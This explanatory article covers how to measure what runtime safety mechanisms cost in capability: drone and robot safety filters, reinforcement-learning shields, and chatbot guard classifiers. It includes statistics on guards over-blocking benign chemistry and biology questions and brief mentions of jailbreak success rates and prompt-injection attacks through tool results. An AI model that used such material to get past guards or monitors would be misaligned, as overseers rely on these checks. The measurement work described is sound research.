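# How to Measure Fairly What Runtime Safety Mechanisms Cost in Capability

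## What is a runtime safety mechanism, and what can it cost?

A runtime safety mechanism is a component that checks, changes or blocks what an AI system does while the system is in use. On a robot, it may replace a movement command that would lead to a collision. On a chatbot, it may stop a harmful request before it reaches the model, or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. The mechanism acts only on the system's inputs and outputs and leaves the system itself unchanged. Such mechanisms prevent accidents and misuse, but they can also make the system worse at legitimate tasks, and this loss is called their capability cost.

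### A drone and a chemistry question

*3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) describes an early demonstration on drones. Two pilots flew quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors, straight at each other. Avoidance software overrode both pilots and steered the drones around each other. Once the drones were clear, the software went back to following the speed and direction the pilots commanded.

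Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, measured the effects of an override of this kind in simulation. A controller steers a drone along a fixed path that runs through an obstacle. A safety filter, or shield, checks each acceleration that the controller commands. If the command would breach the required clearance, the filter substitutes the closest command that would not. With one obstacle in the way, the drone's typical distance from its path rose from 0.050 m without the filter to 0.908 m with it. Its control effort, a running total of squared acceleration, rose from 2.559 to 10.893. Taken alone, these figures exaggerate the filter's harm to performance, because the unfiltered drone kept to its path only by passing about 0.26 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1.15 m, where a real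 aircraft would have crashed.

In the chatbot case, Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a set of guard models, separate AI systems that read the traffic and flag possible misuse. When a guard flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The pseudonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 that month on 120 academic multiple-choice questions through Anthropic's coding tool. The guards blocked 9 of the 15 questions on college chemistry. One of the nine asked why infrared spectroscopy helps to determine the structure of organic molecules, which is ordinary coursework. A student who asked it through the coding tool would have got an error message about Anthropic's usage policy and no answer from either model. Opus 4.8, run as a control, answered all 120 questions.

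Chemistry is hard to guard because the same answer can support legitimate research or harmful activity, as Sehwag (2026) points out in *Introducing DualChem*. Anthropic tuned the guards to err towards blocking so that it could release the model sooner, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gives a similar warning about an earlier model's filters against weapons-related content.

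### Why a runtime mechanism is easier to price than safety training

Safety training changes the model itself. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the usual method, in which developers shift a model's behaviour before release by rewarding preferred responses and penalising undesirable ones. They distinguish this from external safeguards, which screen the model's inputs and outputs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *SoK*, where they define a guardrail as a defence that does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

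Safety training and runtime mechanisms can both make a system refuse too much, but only a runtime mechanism can be switched off. A developer can therefore measure how much capability is lost to the mechanism by running the same tasks twice, once with it on and once with it off. Apart from chance variation, any difference between the two runs is due to the mechanism. Measuring the loss from safety training would require a second model that went through the same training minus the safety part, and the two models would probably differ in other small ways too.

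Anthropic offers something close to such a pair. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, though at launch only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic can also change the safeguards without changing the model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85%. Smaller changes can come within days. For Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was handed over to the weaker model, but by the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Any measurement of how a safeguard affects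 capability therefore needs to include the date it was made.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that also act while a system is still learning by trial and error. Such a shield shapes what the system learns, so switching it off afterwards does not bring back the system that would have emerged without it.

Outsiders usually cannot turn a commercial chatbot's safety mechanisms on or off, so they have to infer from what the system returns whether the model declined or a separate safeguard blocked the answer. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, did this for a set of specialist medical exam questions. Of Fable 5's 305 refusals, 266 came back with no text. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system still blocked. Both patterns fit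 a block from outside the model better than a polite refusal by the model itself.

### The vocabulary of control and classification

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do based on what it observes. A drone's policy might turn its position and speed into an acceleration, and a language model's policy turns the conversation so far into a reply. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the environment gives the system a numerical reward after each step, and the return is the sum of those rewards over a run. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold even if meeting it lowers the return. In the running example of Könighofer and colleagues, a drone's task is to deliver a package and its constraint is never to crash into a building. Designers write the constraint independently of the delivery task, so task performance and safety need separate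 scores.

Because a mechanism can rarely be certain that something is dangerous, it estimates the risk and intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold. One type of shield estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation of the constraint, while a guard model typically scores how harmful a text looks. Either can produce a false positive, which is an intervention against something harmless, such as the spectroscopy question, or a false negative, which is a harmful request or an unsafe action that gets through. The table shows made-up counts of both errors for an imaginary guard model that reads 10,000 requests.

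| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | 9,702 | 198 (false positives) | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests | 10 (false negatives) | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,712 | 288 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the guard blocks, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that it allows, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or 31%. More than two thirds of the blocked requests are therefore benign, even though the guard blocks only 2% of benign requests. Overall accuracy is 97.9%, but a guard that blocked nothing would score 99%.

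Precision depends on the share of requests that are harmful, so published figures can mislead. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard with 99.03% precision, a false positive rate of 9.05% and a false negative rate of 3.30%. Nearly every block was correct, yet the guard stopped one benign prompt in eleven. These figures are consistent only if about nine in ten test prompts were harmful. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

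A stricter threshold moves requests from the "allowed" column to the "blocked" column in both rows, so the guard stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Developers may fix one rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. In one experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Better training can ease the trade-off, since a more accurate classifier may block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic presents its August update as this kind of improvement and reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no figure for the harmful requests it misses.

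### The forms the loss takes

The most obvious loss is a task that does not get done. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a script ordered a real drone to a point 30 m outside its geofence, the virtual boundary of its permitted area. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed. If someone had a legitimate reason to send it there, the mission failed. A chatbot's refusals also leave users' tasks undone. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

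A safety mechanism may also make the result of a task worse. The filtered drone strayed from its path, and a Fable 5 user whose request passes to Opus 4.8 gets an answer from a less capable model. The mechanism may also delay the task. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated swarms of drones that arrange themselves into a picture, and found that a collision filter made them 14–23% slower. Without the filter, all 720 runs ended with collisions, so the faster times come from a simulation in which drones keep flying after they collide.

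Sometimes a mechanism requires more computation but the user notices no difference. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, collects Anthropic's figures for this overhead. The guard models Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, and the company says their successors add roughly 1%. Finally, a mechanism can hand the task to a person, for instance by pausing an AI agent until somebody approves a payment. The task may then succeed as often as before, but the approval takes up that person's time, which a benchmark that counts only completed tasks does not measure.

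### Capability cost

For the losses that show up in task performance, the definition is a subtraction:

capability cost = U(without) − U(with)

U is average performance on a stated set of legitimate tasks. It might be the share of exam questions answered correctly, the average return, or the share of parcels delivered. Where a lower score is better, as with the drone's distance from its path, U is the negative of the score. "Without" refers to the baseline, which is the system the protected one is compared with. In the simplest case, the baseline is the same system with the mechanism off.

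In the imaginary example, only the 9,900 benign requests count. Suppose the model alone answers 90% of them well, and the ones that the guard blocks are no harder than the rest. Refusing 198 requests lowers the share of good answers to 88.2%, a capability cost of 1.8 percentage points. If a weaker model took over those 198 and answered 80% of them well, the share would be 89.8% and the cost only 0.2 points. The false positive rate is 2% either way. Wang and colleagues use that rate as their measure of lost utility. It is a convenient stand-in, but it ignores how much each wrongful intervention reduces the quality of the answers. For delay and memory use, where higher is worse, they subtract the value without the guard from the value with it. These figures should be reported alongside the capability cost, since combining them into one total would require an exchange rate between seconds and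 correct answers.

How often a guard blocks harmless requests depends on the tasks, so the rate can't be interpreted without naming them. *PGuard* (2026) gives results for one family of guard models on several kinds of harmless material. On test sets for over-refusal, the refusal of requests that deserve an answer, the guards blocked between 6.12% and 15.35% of prompts on average. They blocked 3.69–5.05% of requests in benign text traffic and 0.11–0.60% in benign traffic that mixes text with other media. The spread for Fable 5 was wider still. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* found that the guards blocked none of 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics and all 15 on high-school biology, while Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. These findings are compatible because blocking varies by subject, and a biology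 teacher would be blocked far more often than an economist using the same product.

The baseline matters as much, and together with the choice of score it can determine whether a mechanism appears to reduce or improve performance. The filter adds 0.858 m to the distance between Rahmadiansah's drone and its path. If the score is safe arrivals, the filter improves performance, because the drone never arrives safely without it. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 scores 79.7% on MedQA if refusals count as wrong. That is 16.9 points below the 96.6% it scored on the questions it answered, and 15.3 points below the 95.0% that Opus 4.8 scored on the whole test. Neither baseline is Fable 5 with its guards off, which the definition requires.

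A mechanism's cost should be reported together with the protection it achieves, because a mechanism that never intervenes has no cost. Rahmadiansah also flew the simulated drone past three obstacles under different acceleration limits. At a limit of 0.75 m/s², the filter kept the drone clear, with a typical distance from the path of 0.826 m. At 0.5 m/s², the drone could no longer swerve hard enough, and that distance fell to 0.397 m. At 352 recorded moments no safe command existed, so the simulation applied the controller's ordinary command, cut to the acceleration limit, and the drone went 1.415 m into the forbidden zone. Judged by distance from the path alone, the filter would have seemed less costly at the lower limit. The figures that *Exstill* gives for Anthropic's 2025 guard models are more informative because they cover both protection and cost. The success rate of 10,000 synthetic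 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on the company's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

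## Against which baseline should the cost be measured?

Capability cost is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a warehouse robot's fastest delivery route crosses a loading bay full of forklifts. The robot earns a return of 100 by driving through the bay and 80 by taking the best route around it. The operator installs a safety filter that stops the robot at the edge of the bay, but the robot keeps driving up to the edge and backing off, and its return falls to 65. After retraining with the filter on, it goes around the bay from the start and earns 78.

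Suppose also that the robot would earn 70 under a rival filter and 0 if it stayed parked at its charging point. The operator can then compare the filtered robot's 65 with five baselines.

| Baseline | Return | Filtered robot's result | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot, no filter | 100 | 35 lower | What changes when the filter goes on? |
| Best robot that stays out of the bay | 80 | 15 lower | How much is lost beyond what the rule demands? |
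| Robot retrained with the filter on | 78 | 13 lower | How much would retraining recover? |
| Same robot, rival filter | 70 | 5 lower | Which filter suits this task better? |
| Parked robot | 0 | 65 higher | Is the filtered robot useful at all? |

### The price of the constraint and the excess cost

The apparent cost of 35 splits into two parts with different causes:

unprotected − filtered = (unprotected − best safe) + (best safe − filtered)

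35 = 20 + 15

Every robot that stays out of the bay loses 20 in return because of the constraint, however good its filter. The 15 is the excess loss from the mechanism, which is return that a safe robot could have earned and this one did not. Retraining cuts the excess from 15 to 2. An engineer can try to reduce the excess, but reducing the 20 requires changing the rule or moving the forklifts.

The split also guards against being misled by a weak baseline. A badly trained robot might earn 70 through the bay and 60 with the filter. The filter's apparent cost is only 10, but the robot with the filter earns 20 less than the best safe route would.

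In most real tasks, nobody knows the best safe return, but researchers can substitute the best return that any safe system has reached so far. The true optimum is at least that high. If it is higher, the substitute understates the excess cost and overstates the loss due to the constraint itself by the same amount.

### Credit for unsafe shortcuts

The unprotected system is the easiest baseline to run, and it is a fair one when the system rarely does anything unsafe. But if the score doesn't penalise violations, the baseline is misleading because its score includes gains from behaviour that the mechanism is meant to prevent. The robot's score of 100, for example, includes the time it saved by driving among the forklifts. Similarly, Rahmadiansah's unfiltered drone stayed close to its path only by flying through the obstacle.

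Some theoretical guarantees use this baseline too. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) contains a proof that a filtered policy cannot fall too far below the unfiltered one:

J(filtered) ≥ J(unfiltered) − √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected discounted return, a sum in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. ε is the most that a single action can change the expected return compared with the policy's usual behaviour. δ is an upper limit on how far the filter shifts the policy's choice of actions in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

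The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400, while a system that earns between 0 and 1 per step can never collect more than 100. It also has no term for the reward lost to the constraint itself. A filter that keeps a robot off a high-reward shortcut has to change the robot's actions a great deal, so δ is large in the cases where much of the loss is unavoidable.

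### A theorem about the excess cost

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost against the best safe policy instead, and proves that under certain conditions the excess cost shrinks to zero with training.

They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(· | s, a) giving the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. They add a set of failure states that the system must never enter, meaning that the probability of failure must be exactly zero.

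A system can be outside the failure states and still be unable to avoid them, like a car travelling fast towards a wall one metre away. Oh and colleagues therefore define Ω\*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω\*.

A perfect filter φ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. For every state in Ω\* it has to meet two conditions:

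1. φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a is.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the original one with the filter made part of the environment. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a), so the next state follows P(· | s, φ(s, a)) and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). The learner needs no information about the filter, and no action it proposes leads to failure.

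The theorem makes three claims about this process:

- **Safety.** Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves Ω\*.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best safe policy in the original process. (This ε is a shortfall in return, unrelated to the ε in the bound above.)

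The optimality claim follows from the two conditions, which together ensure that the filtered process can execute every safe action and no unsafe one. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered process is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action in the original. Both problems have the same Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so the two optimal values are equal.

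The result depends heavily on its assumptions. A perfect filter must exist, and the filter, dynamics and rewards must not change over time. The rewards must also be bounded. Every training episode must begin inside Ω\*, which must not be empty. Some technical conditions must hold so that the probabilities are well defined, and the algorithm's own requirements, such as enough exploration, must still be met with the filter on.

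For the warehouse robot, the theorem applies to the gap between 78 and 80, not to the 20 points between 80 and 100. Oh and colleagues describe their result as showing that a sufficiently permissive filter does not degrade asymptotic performance. That is true relative to the best safe policy, but a reader who compares against the unprotected robot would take it for a much stronger claim.

### The tests in Safety Gymnasium

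Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Both use a small two-wheeled car. In Goal, the car must drive to a target without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross a wall.

They built two filters around a learned fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the situation is safe, and hands control to the fallback if it is not. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the car can come safely to a near stop. Because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, this second filter guarantees safety.

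The experiments compared the two filters with unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter produced no violations during task training. The value-based filter produced some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. Policies trained under either filter matched or exceeded SAC and CPO in final return, and on Circle the rollout-based filter gave a clearly higher return than unfiltered SAC.

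A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, so the result on Circle means unfiltered SAC had not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by preventing unproductive crashes into the wall. Their SAC baseline also differs from the unprotected robot in the warehouse because its episodes ended at the first violation. It therefore lost all later reward and had little to gain from unsafe shortcuts. None of the comparison systems is the best safe policy, which nobody has computed for these tasks, so the results fit the theorem but don't measure the excess cost directly.

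The step counts also favour the filters. Training the fallback took a further 2 million steps, at least 13 times the budget for the task itself. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter on each task and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. CPO used a smaller network than the other methods, with 64 units per layer instead of 256. It reached the same return on Goal when they trained it to convergence.

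### Strict filters, short training and fixed policies

A filter that is stricter than necessary breaks the second condition because it changes some actions that were already safe. Training then leads to the best policy the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe one. Suppose the warehouse filter also closes the aisle next to the loading bay, and the best remaining route earns 72. More training cannot raise the robot's score above 72, so the 8 points of excess cost are permanent. A filter that is too lax breaks the first condition. The robot may then earn more than 80, but only by entering the bay.

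Short training leaves a different kind of gap. The theorem describes what happens as the learner approaches the optimum but gives no rate of convergence. The 2 points between the retrained robot and the best safe route could come from a filter that is slightly too strict or from unfinished training. Training for longer is one way to find out, since it can close only a gap caused by unfinished training.

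In practice, designers also have to use approximate filters. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot through a learned filter and applied the theorem of Oh and colleagues to the ideal version of their method. They state that the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the robot they deployed. In a task where the humanoid walks while keeping clear of a protected region, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The missing 3% is an apparent cost, but the figure does not show how much of that return any safe walker would have to give up.

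The theorem does not cover a policy trained without the filter, even if the filter is perfect. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a policy can do badly because the usual filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, which keeps the change in the action small but may lose a lot of return. When the warehouse robot tries to enter the bay, the filter makes it stop at the edge because that is the closest safe action, even though turning round would bring the highest return.

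### A drone trained with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a system gains from training with its safety filter. Their filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion and makes the smallest correction that leaves the drone a safe path. They changed training in three ways: they used the filter to correct the drone's actions, reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and started every episode from a state that the filter could certify as safe.

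A simulated Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, had to follow a figure of eight for 250 steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step for staying close to a moving reference point. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would violate them, and no safe policy could reach the maximum return of 250. The table gives average returns for five of the training methods.

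| Training | Return without filter | Return with filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 | 21.9 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 | 11.9 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 1 | 206.8 | 199.1 | 7.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight of 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 | −182.9 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.0 |

The best filtered return, 214.1, can be used to roughly split the apparent loss of 21.9 points in the top row. At least 13.9 of those points were avoidable, because another policy recovered them under the same filter, so the constraint itself accounts for at most 8.0.

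The last column is a poor guide to which policy to fly. Among the three policies trained without the filter, the one with the smallest difference also has the lowest filtered return. Its apparent cost is small because it was already cautious and had less return to lose. The policy with the highest filtered return has a large negative cost because its return collapses when the filter is switched off. That policy had come to depend on the filter, so its unfiltered return describes a system that nobody would use.

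The differences between good training methods are less certain. Training with the filter beat the best penalty-trained policy by 3.8 points, but returns varied by about 14 points around each average, across different starting positions and only five training runs.

The choice of baseline matters even more in the flights with a real Crazyflie. With the filter on in every flight, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 263.5 out of 375. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1, a gain of 20%. But a policy trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and against that baseline the gain is only 1.4%. The penalty-trained policy also flew more smoothly, with control inputs that changed less from step to step. One filter-trained policy was almost as smooth, but scored only 305.5.

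On this evidence, much of the 20% came from teaching the drone to respect the limits, which a simple penalty also achieved. Filtering also prevents most violations during training, a benefit that the return does not reflect but that matters for training on real hardware. In simulation, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty broke the constraints in 82.8% of its training steps, against about 0.2% for those trained with the filter. However, the filter made each simulated training step take about five times as much computing time.

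### When many proposals become one action

Training with a filter can also go wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse one reason, which they call action aliasing. They study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose the safe range of a drone's thrust ends at 0.5. Proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.5, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. With several controls, aliasing affects all the unsafe actions that lie straight out from the same point on the boundary of the safe set.

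Aliasing removes information that the learner needs. In many algorithms, a second network, the critic, estimates each action's return, and training adjusts the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. If the best thrust is 0.3 and the policy proposes 0.9, small changes to that proposal don't affect the return. An accurate critic's estimate is therefore flat around 0.9, so the policy has no slope to follow back to the safe range.

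Developers can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy and compute the slope through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. Learning still differs, because the slope in the outward direction always vanishes when the filter is inside the policy. When the filter is in the environment, an imperfect critic may still have some slope in that direction, so its errors can help.

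The usual remedy is a reward penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action, which trains the policy to move back towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties and related remedies on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per method. On a pendulum-balancing task, the common algorithm A2C averaged a return of −177.1 with the filter and no remedy. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the average to −24.6, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156.4. Adding the distance to the policy's loss function instead raised it to −7.1. Every reward in this task is zero or negative, so no safe policy could average more than 7.1 points above that. Almost all of the original shortfall therefore came from a failure of learning, but a researcher who ran only the version without a remedy would have attributed it to the filter.

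Penalties can also do harm. In a navigation task where an obstacle always lies between start and goal, the best safe route runs close to the danger. A2C averaged −19.5 on this task without a penalty and −56.1 with the largest penalty.

The number of interventions cannot replace the return in such comparisons. With another algorithm, TD3, the largest penalty reduced interventions on the pendulum to zero, but the average return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. The policy had learned to avoid the filter but performed the task worse. Guarantees about the amount of correction have the same limitation. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for future corrections and bounds its total correction over a run relative to the optimum. The bound can loosen as runs get longer, and even a tight bound would not show how much return was lost.

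### Rivals, refusals and rules

Someone choosing between mechanisms mainly needs to know how they compare with each other. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately, so the win rate reflects safety as well as skill. Robots trained and deployed with the same learned filter won more often than robots trained by eight other safe learning methods. The study also extends Oh and colleagues' theorem to two-player games, provided both players have perfect filters and keep to safe moves.

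A tournament like this ranks the methods but doesn't show how far the winner falls short of the best safe player. If the score leaves out safety, the ranking can also favor the laxest mechanism. Zhang and colleagues avoid the second problem in two of their tests by comparing returns only among methods that had no violations when started from points where safety was possible.

The trivial baseline, a robot that stops or a chatbot that refuses everything, sets the bottom of the scale, which is not always zero. In the drone task of *Safety Filtering While Training*, a drone that always stayed half a metre from its reference point would still score about 152 of the 250 points. A drop from 222.1 to 200.2 is therefore a tenth of the score but a larger share of the range between poor and good flying. The guards blocked all 15 of Fable 5's high-school biology questions, so on those questions the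 protected system did no better than one that refuses every request.

For a guard model, the best system that obeys the constraint is the same chatbot with a guard that makes no mistakes. If such a guard could separate legitimate requests from harmful ones, the constraint would cause no loss, and the whole measured loss would be excess. All 1.8 percentage points lost in the imaginary example with 10,000 requests are excess in this sense. In chemistry, a rule may forbid an answer to everyone because a poisoner could use it. Even a perfect guard then has to refuse the student, so that refusal counts as loss from the constraint rather than as excess.

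Blocking the coursework question about infrared spectroscopy was almost certainly excess cost. Anthropic's August update is harder to categorize because it changed both the rules and the classifier. Biology-related handovers fell partly because the rules became less restrictive and partly because the classifier became more accurate, but how much each contributed is unknown.

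## How can mechanisms set to different strictness be compared?

Even against a fair baseline, a single figure for capability loss describes a mechanism at only one setting. Operators can make most runtime safety mechanisms stricter or laxer, and each setting gives a different operating point, meaning a level of protection and the capability loss that comes with it. Together, these points form the mechanism's trade-off curve. A published result usually gives only one point on the curve, so two studies that test the same two mechanisms at different settings can rank them in opposite orders even if both are correct.

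### The strictness setting in each field

| Mechanism | Setting | Stricter when the setting is |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter on a robot | Gain | Lower |
| Filter that must find a safe backup plan | Planning horizon | Shorter |
| Shield that estimates the chance of a violation | Tolerated risk | Lower |
| Safe reinforcement learning method | Cost limit | Lower |
| Guard model that scores how harmful a text looks | Threshold for blocking | Lower |

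A barrier function h measures how far a robot is from danger, for example its distance from a wall. The filter lets h shrink no faster than the gain α times its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

A robot two metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 m/s with a gain of 1 per second, but at only 1 m/s with a gain of 0.5. If the filter's model of the robot were exact, the robot would not hit the wall at either gain. The lower gain leaves more room for sensor errors and delays, but makes the robot slower.

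Shortening the planning horizon can make a mechanism stricter or laxer. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues gives the simulated car 100 steps to come safely to a near stop. With a limit of 20 steps, the filter would be stricter, because it would also reject actions after which the car needs 30 steps. A shield that only checks for collisions in the next few steps becomes laxer with a shorter horizon, because it misses collisions further ahead.

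Changing the cost limit, which caps a policy's expected violations, usually requires retraining the policy. Some guard models have no threshold and return only a yes or a no. Operators can adjust the strictness of these models by rewriting their instructions, but not in fine steps.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose guard A blocks 95% of harmful requests and loses 6% of benign tasks, while guard B blocks 85% and loses 2%. B loses fewer benign tasks at these settings, but when the operator tightens it until it also blocks 95%, it loses 9%, compared with A's 6%. The table gives more points on the two hypothetical curves.

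| Harmful requests blocked | Benign tasks lost with A | Benign tasks lost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 5% | 4% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% |
| 99% | 12% | 20% |

The curves cross between block rates of 90% and 95%, so an operator who can accept a tenth of harmful requests getting through loses less capability with B, while a stricter operator loses less with A.

### Comparing whole curves

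The simplest remedy is to set both mechanisms to the same level of protection and compare how much capability is lost with each. When both block 95% of harmful requests, the loss is 6% with A and 9% with B. This result holds only at that level and depends on an accurate match. If B was measured at 95% but really blocks 92%, its loss is only about 6%, the same as A's, so a three-point error in measuring protection would hide the whole difference. Two mechanisms with the same overall rate may also miss different requests, and one may miss the most dangerous ones. Developers can instead match the loss and compare protection, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

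Even a rough match in strictness can be informative when the mechanisms' effects on capability differ greatly. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests guards that check each step an AI agent plans. In one test, the results returned by the agent's tools contained hostile instructions. With a guard called TS-Guard, the attacks succeeded in 4.24% of cases and the agent completed the user's original task in 0.59%. With the paper's own guard, Tri-Guard, the figures were 6.05% and 61.59%. The difference of 1.8 percentage points in attack success is unlikely to explain the difference of 61 points in completed tasks. Tri-Guard can prompt the agent to revise a plan and continue, whereas with TS-Guard the agent refused in 94.63% of cases.

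Pareto dominance doesn't require an exact match. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both protection and capability loss and better on one of them. A at 95% dominates B at 95%, but not B at 85%, which gives less protection but loses less capability. One curve dominates another if it loses no more capability at any level of protection and loses less at some. Dominance often gives no ranking, though. The curves for A and B cross, so neither dominates. Tri-Guard doesn't dominate TS-Guard either, because it let slightly more attacks succeed, even though the agent with TS-Guard completed only 0.59% of its tasks, which makes it useless to almost anyone.

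Summarising a curve in a single number requires deciding which parts of the curve count. Guard models are usually compared on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful requests blocked against the share of benign requests blocked. The area under the whole curve includes settings that nobody would use, such as a guard that blocks half of all benign requests, while a partial area covers only a chosen band. If every blocked benign request is a lost task, comparing partial areas for A and B amounts to comparing their average loss within a band of protection. Between 80% and 90% protection, A loses 4.0% on average and B loses 2.3%. Between 90% and 99%, A loses 7.1% and B loses 10.1%. Because the better mechanism depends on the band, researchers should choose the band before they see the results. The ROC curve also counts every blocked benign request as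 an equal loss, even if a weaker model then answers some of them well.

Hypervolume is a similar measure that can include more axes, such as delay. The researcher picks a poor reference point and measures the region between it and the operating points. This region includes every combination that at least one operating point dominates. With the reference at 80% protection and an 8% loss, B scores 50 and A scores 45. With the reference moved to a 20% loss, A scores higher, at 257 to B's 225. The score can also rise when a developer reports more points from the same curve, so both mechanisms need equally dense measurements.

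A weighted sum of harms makes the value judgement explicit. If w is the number of lost benign tasks that are as bad as one missed harmful request, then

total harm = w × missed harmful requests + lost benign tasks

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Mechanism A, set to catch 95% of them, misses 5 and loses 594 benign tasks. Mechanism B, set to catch 85%, misses 15 and loses 198. A is the better choice if w, the number of lost benign tasks that count as much as one missed harmful request, is above about 40. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, w would have to exceed about 400. The choice therefore depends on how common harmful requests are, which operators rarely know, and on the value of w, which people can reasonably dispute. Using a single w also treats all missed requests as equally serious.

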